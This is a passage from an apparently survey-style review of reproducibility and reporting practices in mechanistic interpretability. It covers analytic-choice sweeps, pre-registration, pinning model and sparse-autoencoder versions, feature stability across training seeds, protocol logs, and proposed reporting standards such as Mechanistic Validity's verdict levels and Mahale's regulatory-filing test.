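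The analyses also don't all deserve equal weight. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections, and accuracy on the task rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. Many researchers would reject the least accurate circuits before drawing any conclusions, and requiring a minimum accuracy could raise or lower $\pi^*$.

The sweep covers one model and one task, so its numbers can't be applied to SAE features. A researcher making a claim about a feature could still use its method by varying the word list, the coherence filter and the set of controls, and reporting the share of combinations that support the claim. Mahale also uses $\pi^*$ as the basis of a procedure for regulatory filings.

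### Pre-registration

Researchers pre-register a study when they publish a dated plan, including the thresholds and decision rules, before seeing the results. This stops them from quietly moving a threshold after a near miss. Mahale committed the plan to a public repository before the sweep, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, and logged later deviations. In Huang's larger run on attention heads, the apparent difference between copying and arithmetic shrank, which shows the benefit of pre-registration.

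Less formal records of when choices were made also help. Li fixed the main criteria before evaluating any prediction and marked each analysis added later. Guo and colleagues open their paper with an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by their importance test barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They disclose that they wrote the rule for picking this example after the main analysis, so readers can treat it as an illustration.

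An analysis that follows its plan can still mislead readers if the plan specifies the wrong quantities. Mahale planned to compare the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. Across all sizes together, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than the random ones (73.2% against 67.7%), which makes circuit discovery look less stable than chance. This happens because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component, so it always leads to the same statement and lowers the random average. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%. Mahale also planned to test whether the statements differed more than the circuits' answers did. The test passed easily on the pooled data but failed at six of ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports the breakdown by size alongside the planned results, which would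 have misled readers on their own.

Pre-registration doesn't guarantee that the tools will work. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed in all 220 of its runs, so Mahale excluded it and reported the failure.

Locking a plan doesn't erase what researchers learned beforehand. Mahale had learned from a trial of six cells that the size rule would discard analyses unevenly, and disclosed this before locking the plan. Researchers often need such trials to choose a sensible threshold, as the pilot runs in *Look Before You Steer* illustrate, but they should keep the pilot prompts out of the final test. That study calls its refusal threshold "pre-registered", although its main text gives neither a date nor a registry. Without a dated record, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the threshold before seeing the results.

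## Versions of the model, the dictionary and the protocol

Suppose a paper reports that ablating feature 4120 cuts refusals by 40 percentage points. Another team might rerun the experiment to see whether it also gets 40, which requires the exact files and software. It might test whether the result holds with a different dictionary. For that, it has to train a second dictionary and look for a feature that does the same thing, because documentation of the first can't replace a second. Or it might ask whether the researchers chose their prompts and word list before or after they saw the result. It then needs a dated history of the protocol to know which rules produced the number.

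### What to pin

To pin an item is to record it precisely enough that another person would load the same thing. Ten items can change a result about a feature:

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | The exact revision of each | A publisher can replace the files behind a name |
| Chat template | The full text that it wraps around a message | Steering every token also steers the template's tokens |
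| SAE release | Release, file, number of features and sparsity setting | The feature number may lead to a different feature |
| Layer and hook point | How the layers are counted, and where in the layer the edit takes place | "Layer 12" can mean the input or the output of a block |
| Numerical precision | The number format for the model and for the SAE | Coarser rounding can push a feature across a cut-off |
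| Libraries | Versions, builds and hardware | One version number can cover different programs |
| Seeds | Separate seeds for SAE training, data order and text sampling | Fixing one seed leaves the other sources of chance open |
| Prompts | Full text, data split and padded length | Small changes in format can change which features fire |
| Judge model | Revision, instructions and sampling settings | Scores can change even if the steered text does not |
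| Code | The commit, which identifies one exact state of the code | A bug fix can change the result |

A file's name alone does not reliably identify its contents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of several designs and numbered the settings separately for each design. For SAEs with 16,384 features, "trainer 1" means a sparsity penalty of 0.015 for ReLU but 160 active features per token for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a whole batch.

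Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with their own data in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained probes to detect unsafe requests to models that read both images and text. One column in their saved data was named "request", and they predicted in a table caption that probes on this column would score at chance, because the two cases in each pair had the same request. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.96. The column actually held the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, which also reflects the image.

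Formatting belongs on the list even if it leaves the request unchanged. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied 1,000 English prompts in six ways. Two were small edits to words or punctuation, and the others added context or a format wrapper. They measured SAE features on the same stretch of the original text each time. In all 27 public SAEs tested, from eight language models, context and wrappers changed the features more than small edits did. If the average change in each SAE counts as 1, the difference was 0.874, which works out to about 1.29 for context and wrappers and 0.42 for small edits. Mei and Ma measured only features that changed consistently across variants, and they didn't test chat templates specifically. But a chat template is a format wrapper, so a report should include it because it could easily affect which features fire.

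### Exact and approximate repetition

Two computers may not produce identical files even when every item except the hardware is pinned. A computer rounds the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A neural network adds up millions of numbers, and the processor, the number of threads and the compiled library can all affect the order.

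*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows how hard these differences are to remove, even for a toy pipeline that runs in about three minutes. Its author, Bal, wanted two runs to produce files with the same SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if a file's contents do. The first attempt failed because the file included the running time. After Bal removed it, the hashes still varied between runs of the same code on the testing service. Bal traced this to parallel threads and to the optimiser's default way of grouping its additions, and fixed both. The hashes still differed between Windows and Linux. Both systems had the same version of PyTorch, the training library, but the two packages were built with different compilers and used different releases of a mathematics library, so they always rounded differently.

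Bal therefore gives two guarantees:

- In one pinned environment, a rerun produces files with identical hashes.
- On any other platform, every number agrees within a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, and counts that depend on a nearby threshold agree within 1.

For a median of 133.8, the tolerance allows a difference of about 0.013. Bal also checks that the comparison can fail, by changing a count by two or a continuous value by 1%.

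Counts need their own tolerance because a tiny numerical difference can move a feature across a threshold. The degraded SAE had 18 recovered features on Linux and 19 on Windows. Bal attributes the extra one to a feature with a cosine of 0.924, near the threshold of 0.90, and reports that every continuous measure agreed to four decimal places. These statements are hard to reconcile because a difference in the fifth decimal place can't raise a cosine from below 0.90 to 0.924. That feature's direction seems to have changed much more than the compared measures did. Publishing each feature's values along with the counts would let readers see such jumps.

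A matching hash shows that the same code gave the same output, but not that the output is typical. When Bal switched to deterministic code, training produced different weights, and far fewer matches in the degraded SAE were causally inert. A deterministic pipeline could have reproduced either count every time, so measuring how much figures like these vary requires runs with other seeds.

Rounding error can look like a real effect. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B an image followed by a request. Each token in this model can draw only on earlier tokens, so removing the request should leave the image activations unchanged, but they changed. In one comparison at the deepest layer tested, removing the request moved them by 2.06. When the team then added neutral filler to the prompt without the request, the image activations moved by 2.60. Prompt length caused these changes, because batches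 of different lengths lead the hardware to add numbers in a different order, and the model ran in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. After the team padded all the prompts to the same length, the difference was exactly zero. An auditor who compares SAE features on long and short prompts could also mistake rounding error for a real difference, particularly with a TopK SAE, where a tiny change in one score can replace one active feature with another.

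### Feature numbers and matching

Hashes and tolerances apply to reruns with the same dictionary. Feature numbers don't carry over to another dictionary, because the training loss doesn't depend on the order of the features. Swapping features 12 and 900, along with their encoder and decoder weights, would leave every SAE reconstruction unchanged.

Features with the same index number in two SAEs can be different. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, and their matching procedure paired feature 2782 in the first with feature 2782 in the second. The two features had nearly perpendicular directions. The label in the smaller run was about the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, while the label in the larger run was about mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

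Researchers who want to find a feature in a new dictionary therefore have to compare directions. Some take the closest direction for each feature. Others use Hungarian matching, which gives every feature one partner and maximizes the total cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine of the closest matches, the share of features with a match above 0.7, and the share of features it calls "shared". To count as shared, a feature must have the same partner whether the researchers match encoder or decoder directions, and both cosines must exceed 0.7. The paper uses absolute cosines, so a direction and its opposite can count as a match.

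A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the two directions are still about 46 degrees apart. A push of length 10 along the matched direction moves the activation by 7 along the original direction and by about 7.1 at right angles to it. If the original feature controls refusal, much of the push's effect could be on something other than refusal.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

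In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, kept 64 active per token and was trained on the same billion activations in the same order, so only the random initialisation differed. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

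By this rule, 52.2% of the features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and 38% were in between. The average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other SAEs, so a feature picked at random has roughly a one in four chance of being absent from the next training run.

The rates depend on the type of SAE. JumpReLU, one of the designs in the comparison, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

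| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

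Unstable features also fired less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%. Removing them did less damage to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many. However, an average over many features can't show that a particular unstable feature has no effect. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy. A label about a fragment of a word is therefore a sign that the feature may be unstable.

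Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE learns the three directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-2,1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(1,-2,2)$$

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three dimensions. But the closest match for any direction has a cosine of $2/3$, just under 0.7, so none of the features counts as recurring.

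In a synthetic test with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the subspace that best captured the unstable features of one SAE also captured those of the other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues say this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. By their measure, the unstable features also fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions (59% to 65%). A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so knowing that a feature lies there does little to identify it.

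### Training data and dictionary size

An SAE can score well on standard tests while its features are still changing. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, using four SAE designs and three language models. SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens often came close to one trained on 500 million in reconstruction and several other scores. For Gemma-2-2B, they also measured how many features matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. A feature has the "same partner" if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same feature in that SAE, and it is "shared" if both cosines also reach 0.7.

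| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Researchers could therefore truthfully report that 67% or 2% of the features in the smallest BatchTopK run "recur", depending on the definition. These figures don't separate the effect of training on less data from ordinary variation between training runs. Two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds would presumably not match perfectly either.

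Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on less data will converge to the same features as the full run if, among other conditions, the best possible dictionary is unique apart from how its features are numbered. If several dictionaries are equally good, as in the example with three directions, training on more data won't determine which one an SAE learns.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller one. The missing features could include finer versions of a broad feature in the smaller SAE and concepts it missed altogether. A report should give the dictionary's size, because a broad refusal feature in a small SAE and a narrow one in a large SAE could have different effects.

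### Ablations in a new dictionary

Two features can point the same way and still fire on different inputs, so matching directions doesn't guarantee matching effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly. The experiments used vision encoders, which turn an image into one vector for each small patch, instead of language models. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the encoder's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

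$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. For example, a matched ablation that changes the output in the same direction but half as much gives exactly 0.25.

Li tried three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, with five SAEs for each combination, and sampled 128 features from each SAE. In the table, a close match has encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7.

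| Setting | All pairs that passed | Close matches that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

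None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so a lenient test doesn't explain the passes.

At DINOv2's layer 6, four in ten close matches failed. The usual cut-off of 0.7 is too low to predict whether an ablation will carry over. A rule that required a decoder cosine of 0.96 and an encoder cosine of 0.71 was wrong for only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li did even better by comparing what the two features add to the activations at the layer where the ablation takes place. For unit directions, the relative squared difference is

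$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how similarly the features fire across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. If $c = 0.98$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the difference is 0.63, so Li's rule predicts a failure even though the directions are almost identical. This rule was wrong for 23 to 34 pairs per setting.

Li tested whether a fitted weighted sum of all the features in a retrained SAE could reproduce the original ablation, as might be expected if retrained SAEs merely divide up the same subspace in different ways. Among pairs that weren't close matches, the sum passed at most 11 times in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048 attempts. At least in these encoders, covering the same region of activation space was not enough to reproduce the edit.

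The low pass rates may partly reflect limited training data. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 images, or about a million DINOv2 tokens, for roughly 80 epochs. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that more varied data could improve the matches.

Coarser findings can hold even when individual features don't reappear. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. But the paper's measure of how concentrated the causal effects are stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks themselves.

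To run a similar test of a control claim in a language model, researchers would train several new SAEs, find the matching refusal feature in each, intervene on each feature, and compare the changes in the refusal rate. Retraining is necessary if they claim that the model itself has a refusal feature that an SAE discovered. If they claim only that adding one particular vector increases refusals, they can publish the vector, and it doesn't matter whether another SAE finds it.

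### A log of the protocol

The protocol behind a result can also have versions. Zhang and colleagues report that their probe for Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of unsafe cases on MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs images with requests, when they split the data by the text of the request. MSSBench uses each photograph with more than one request, so the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test data. When they split the data by image, the probe caught 29.9%. A second pipeline, which split the data by request without first standardising the text, gave 84.0%. Each figure is correct under its own protocol, so readers need to know which protocol produced it.

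A protocol log records such changes. Each entry should give the date, what changed and why, whether the researchers had already seen results that the change could affect, and which claims it supersedes. Zhang and colleagues published a log of 11 claims they had made before submission, with the measurement that overturned each one. One claim was that the probe was 543 times faster than a separate safety check. That figure came from dividing times measured at different batch sizes. A later version had 417, calculated from rounded times, and the final paper has 409. Without the log, someone who had seen an earlier version could easily suspect that the new figure came from a new experiment.

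Another entry describes a bug whose correction overturned the paper's central conclusion. The researchers had stored the data split in a list with two entries per comparison, one for the safe case and one for the unsafe case. Several scripts paired this list with another that had only one entry per comparison. If three comparisons belonged to training, test and calibration, the scripts read the first three entries of "training, training, test, test, calibration, calibration" and put two of the three in the wrong group. In the early tables, the probe that needed less compute was better on every benchmark. After the correction, the better method depended on the benchmark. A second, independent implementation exposed the error, and the team could trace its effects because they had kept the old tables.

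With the five fields filled in from the published account, the entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Not given |
| Change | Read each comparison's split from the correct position in the list |
| Reason | Two implementations disagreed |
| Results already seen | Yes |
| Claim superseded | The cheap probe is better on every benchmark |

The field for results already seen matters even when the change is plainly a correction. Researchers tend to look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them, so a series of fixes can push a result in the direction they hoped for even if each fix is justified. It would be easier to judge whether this had happened if the log also recorded checks that found nothing.

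The log by Zhang and colleagues has no dates and no column for results already seen. It is also inconsistent with another table. The claim that the probe is more sensitive than a separate safety check is marked "superseded" in the log but "refuted" in the table. The claim that routing requests through two stages is counterproductive is marked "superseded" in the table but is missing from the log.

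Li uses a simpler method, putting a dagger next to every analysis added after the planned comparisons were scored. Readers can see that Li set the limit of 0.25 before seeing the results and added the more accurate prediction rule afterward. Li also names the setting used to develop the test and choose the cosine thresholds, and excludes it from the planned comparisons.

### What a public timestamp adds

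Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't provide external proof of when they fixed each rule, so they call their rules "recorded criteria". Their release lists a SHA-256 hash for each file, so readers can confirm that they have the same files as the researchers. The hashes don't show when anyone wrote the files, because a researcher can change a file and calculate a new hash. Git commit dates have the same weakness, since the person who makes a commit can set its date.

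A public timestamp comes from a third party, such as a study registry or an archive that dates its deposits. Researchers who want to keep a plan private can deposit only its hash and publish the plan later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan existed by the date of the deposit.

The deposit date is the latest date on which the researchers could have written the plan, but it doesn't show whether they had already run the experiment. They could also deposit ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, unless the registry makes every deposit visible. To rule out an earlier run, the test has to depend on something that didn't exist at the time of the deposit, such as a model released later or prompts chosen with a random number that a public source announces the next day.

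## Reporting standards proposed so far and the objections to them

A protocol log helps readers only if researchers publish it, and no widely adopted standard requires them to. Several proposals from 2026 would require more disclosure, but they differ on what researchers should report, who has to comply, and who would check.

### Stating assumptions and matching words to evidence

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the largest machine-learning conferences, to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

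1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the kind of evidence that is supposed to single out the cause.
3. A section of the main text numbers the identification assumptions and gives the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
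5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

An example in the proposal is the original study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which found a circuit by activation patching. Under the proposed standard, the paper would have had to state three assumptions: the circuit contains every pathway for the task, patching does not switch on parallel pathways, and the score captures the behaviour. It would also have had to test the first two.

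The fourth requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because two sentences can be enough. A paper on a refusal feature could include this statement: "We assume that this feature represents one concept. If it also fired on ordinary apologies, that would count against the assumption." This gives critics something definite to check. But a paper could meet all five requirements without comparing its feature with any random directions or naming the SAE release.

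Joshi and colleagues offer a form with seven entries, which authors would fill in for themselves. For a refusal feature, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand, the quantity measured | Change in the refusal rate on harmless requests when steering adds the direction at a stated strength |
| Rung of the method | Intervention |
| Rung of the claim | Intervention |
| Does the method reach the claim's rung? | Yes |
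| Alternatives not ruled out | Any push of this length might raise refusals |
| Robustness tested by varying | Two prompt templates |
| Where the claim applies, and not beyond | This model, English requests, one layer |

If the answer to the fourth entry is no, the authors either run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim, for instance from "implements" to "correlates with". The fifth entry is the most useful for an audit. In the example, the form is complete even though nobody has compared the feature with random directions, but readers can see that the comparison is missing.

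Joshi and colleagues say that the form is not meant to raise barriers to publication. Their pilot study gives a reason to apply such rules to whole papers, not just abstracts. Claims went beyond their evidence about as often in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the overstatement.

### Guidelines that researchers keep revising

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue that review should continue after publication. They use the case of two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn group multiplication, an operation from algebra. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods produced results that could not be compared directly.

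One proposal is an online platform where researchers could post replications, negative results or an objection to a single plot at any time. As an example of a result that someone reading only the original paper would miss, the proposal cites a forum comment on the indirect-object circuit. A researcher had retested the circuit with a different method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

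Users of the platform could also propose a guideline, debate it by linking to experiments, and revise it as evidence came in. Professional auditors could then choose from the guidelines that had held up. Software would trace which results a claim depends on and send a warning when one of them failed. The platform needs active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have none yet.

The proposals deliberately set no specific rules, but their appendices contain many examples. Researchers would report their thresholds, interventions, datasets and code in a structured format so that an auditor could recompute the results. They would also include negative controls, check whether features reappear when they retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and keep published model checkpoints under version control.

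The longest example is an imaginary audit of a study about a model that flags possible heart attacks in patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The auditors pin the checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware, code commit and evaluation set, and they reproduce the main result on new prompts. But the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the logit difference (the model's raw score for "urgent" minus its raw score for "non-urgent"), several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

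A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's raw scores are 2 for "urgent", 2 for "non-urgent" and 3 for some irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^2 + e^3} \approx 0.21$$

If patching a component changes the scores to 2, 2.2 and 0, the probability doubles to about 0.42, but only because the irrelevant word's score falls. The logit difference drops from 0 to −0.2, so the model now ranks "non-urgent" higher.

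The auditors reject the study's central claim, but they can do so only because they apply the specific rule that a rise in one label's probability is not enough. The general version of this guideline, elsewhere in the appendix, tells auditors to verify that the metric aligns with the hypothesis, which leaves the hard part to their judgement. Guidelines that stay general would therefore give little help to auditors who do not already know what to look for, who are part of Lan and colleagues' intended audience.

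Barez, who co-wrote the call for continuous review, also worked with colleagues on a list of qualities to evaluate. The list includes stability across seeds and paraphrases, and specificity, which is tested with control behaviours. It does not include items to disclose, so a team could measure all of these qualities and still publish too little for anyone to check the measurements.

### A test for regulatory filings

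The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which has to cover "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale proposes a procedure for deciding whether a claim about a circuit is stable enough to file:

1. The provider lists the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. The provider publishes fixed code that turns any circuit into a statement.
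3. The provider runs the analyses and computes π*, the share that lead to the most common statement, along with the flip rate.
4. The claim is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$.
5. The provider reports both figures, the share of analyses discarded under each option, and a breakdown of any pooled result.

With $\alpha = 0.10$, at least nine in ten analyses must agree. Mahale considers the procedure practical because the regulator does not need to decide which analysis is correct. Mahale's own circuits fail even at the loosest tolerance in the study, which requires 80% agreement. The coarsest statement, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9% agreement.

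However, a provider could pass by choosing convenient options. In Mahale's sweep, all 2,067 analyses that selected a circuit of 10,000 connections led to the same statement. A provider who declared only circuits of that size defensible would reach a π* of 1, but a regulator would learn very little from the statement because such a circuit contains nearly a third of the model's connections. The citation rule limits this kind of selection, but someone still has to judge whether the list of options is complete and whether the statement is informative. Those judgments require much of the expertise the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

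Published methods could agree and still be wrong, since they could all share a flaw. Providers may also never need the procedure. Lan and colleagues point out that transparency regulations prescribe how transparent a system must be but not the method, so a provider may be able to comply without filing a circuit.

### Verdict levels

Mechanistic Validity is a website with a framework for grading claims about circuits. Its home page names no author or institution, and its taxonomy page was last updated on 16 May 2026, so readers have to judge the framework by its content. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five levels, each of which includes the conditions of the levels below it:

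| Level | Main evidence added |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating a random control of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour largely on its own, affects other behaviours much less, and holds up across variations such as prompts or seeds |
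| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or another model size |
| Validated | The function of every component is known, a new quantitative prediction has come true, and researchers have tested the limits of the claim |

Two further verdicts are not part of this ranking. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and "disconfirmed" if a prediction failed or the effect turned out to be an artefact. A full verdict also includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the next experiment needed, and the scope of the claim. The weakest area limits the claim's level, so a strong steering result can't make up for an unreliable measurement.

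Under Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, a claim can also be downgraded from "causally suggestive" to "proposed" if its effect turns out to be indistinguishable from that of random controls. The verdict therefore depends on passing a null control, a condition that neither Lin and Liu nor Joshi and colleagues impose.

The framework is not yet consistent enough for two auditors to reach the same verdict. *Verdicts* ranks "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported", while Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks it below. *The Five Validity Types* also states that no published paper has reached "validated", although *Verdicts* gives a study of a toy network that does modular addition as an example of that level. *Verdicts* accepts one well-characterised ablation method for "mechanistically supported", but Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires at least two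 variants.

The levels also fit control claims badly, because they rank claims by how well researchers understand the model's own mechanism, and a control claim doesn't depend on that. A claim stays at the lowest level without evidence from ablation. Suppose steering a feature raises refusals by 40 points more than steering its matched controls, but ablating it changes nothing because the model never activates it during ordinary refusals. Steering the feature has a specific effect on refusal, yet the control claim would be at the same level as a claim about a probe that nobody has tested by intervention.

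Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates SAE features, as a class, between "proposed" and "causally suggestive". It objects that researchers typically choose activation thresholds after seeing the data, that labels such as "deception" go further than the evidence supports, and that hardly anyone measures off-target effects. These objections fairly describe many papers, but some of the gaps have since narrowed. For example, Yang and colleagues measured the side effects of SAE steering, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 dictionaries for the same layer. A rating that covers a whole class of claims should therefore state when it was made.

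The same page illustrates why a report of an intervention needs to give units. According to the page, clamping a typical strong feature, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, at ten times its activation or more makes the output incoherent. But Templeton and colleagues got readable text about the bridge by clamping that feature at ten times its highest observed activation.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a sequence of tests instead of levels. Researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before anyone generates the test data, and check it on models they have not yet examined. They then intervene at several strengths, with controls, and finally test whether the claim holds on new kinds of data.

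### What each proposal covers

| Proposal | Controls | Thresholds | Versions | Claim wording | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Not required | Not required | Not required | Causal or associational, stated in the abstract | Conference reviewers |
| Joshi and colleagues | Missing ones can appear under "alternatives not ruled out" | Not required | Not required | Rung of the claim compared with rung of the method | The authors |
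| Lan and colleagues (examples only) | Null baselines and negative controls | Reported in a structured format | Checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware and code | Claims compared with what the methods can find | Platform users and professional auditors |
| Mahale | Not required | Declared and varied | Not required beyond published code for the statement | Generated by fixed code | A regulator or assessment body |
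| Mechanistic Validity | Random control of the same size, from the second level up | Tolerance for reproducing the behaviour | Not a condition of any level | Level of description and scope | Not specified |

Only Lan and colleagues cover all four subjects, and their examples are not binding. The largest gap is in reporting versions. An author could satisfy every other proposal in the table without recording which SAE file contains the feature, and then nobody else could steer along the same direction. Random controls are covered almost as poorly. When Mechanistic Validity requires a random control, the control must match the tested components in size but need not match how often they are active.

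### Whether reporting rules work

Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 biology standard, as a precedent. It lists the minimum information that researchers should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The standard spread widely, but publishing it did not make results reproducible. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues had teams of analysts try to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles in *Nature Genetics*. The teams reproduced two in principle and six partially, and could not reproduce the other ten. The main obstacle was missing data, even though the journal's policy required authors to deposit them.

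Medicine has better evidence on whether reporting standards work, because so many journals adopted the same one, a checklist for randomised trials called CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Of 27 aspects of reporting, 25 were more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in those that did not, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Many of the evaluations were of low or unclear quality. Journals that endorse a standard may also have more careful editors to begin with, so CONSORT may explain only part of the difference. Reporting remained incomplete even in the endorsing journals.

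Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking authors for a completed checklist improves reports of animal experiments. The journal *PLOS ONE* requested the ARRIVE checklist for a randomly chosen half of about 1,700 submitted manuscripts. None of the accepted papers in either group complied with every item.

These results favour a short list of items that an editor can verify. They give little support to the idea that a conference could improve interpretability papers much by adding another checklist for authors to complete. An editor can easily see whether a paper gives the number of random directions and a link to the SAE file. It is much harder to judge whether the paper discusses its assumptions "substantively", which is Lin and Liu's fifth requirement, as the disagreements between coders in their own audit suggest.

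Two parts of STREAM, an August 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models, would help with reporting claims about features. It separates a minimum level from full credit, so a report with gaps can still earn recognition for what it includes. It also has developers explain what results would have changed their conclusion. For a refusal feature, they might write, "We would have withdrawn the claim if more than five of our 100 matched controls had raised refusals as much as the feature did." Readers can quickly check such a statement against the results.

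### Fixing rules too early

One objection is that the field is too young, and its methods change too quickly, for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to start a process of drafting and revision, and that nobody should rely on an audit system before it has been tested in practice. They add that general techniques such as steering and activation patching will probably outlast any particular tool, just as good programming habits have outlasted many changes in software. Lin and Liu reply that their protocol imposes no statistical method and only requires authors to state what their experiments already assume.

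The objection is strong against rules that require a particular value or metric. A standard written a few years ago might well have required a high average label score, but Heap and colleagues later found that SAEs trained on random networks can score about as well. Many of the pairs that failed Li's ablation test would have counted as matches under a rule that only required a cosine above 0.7.

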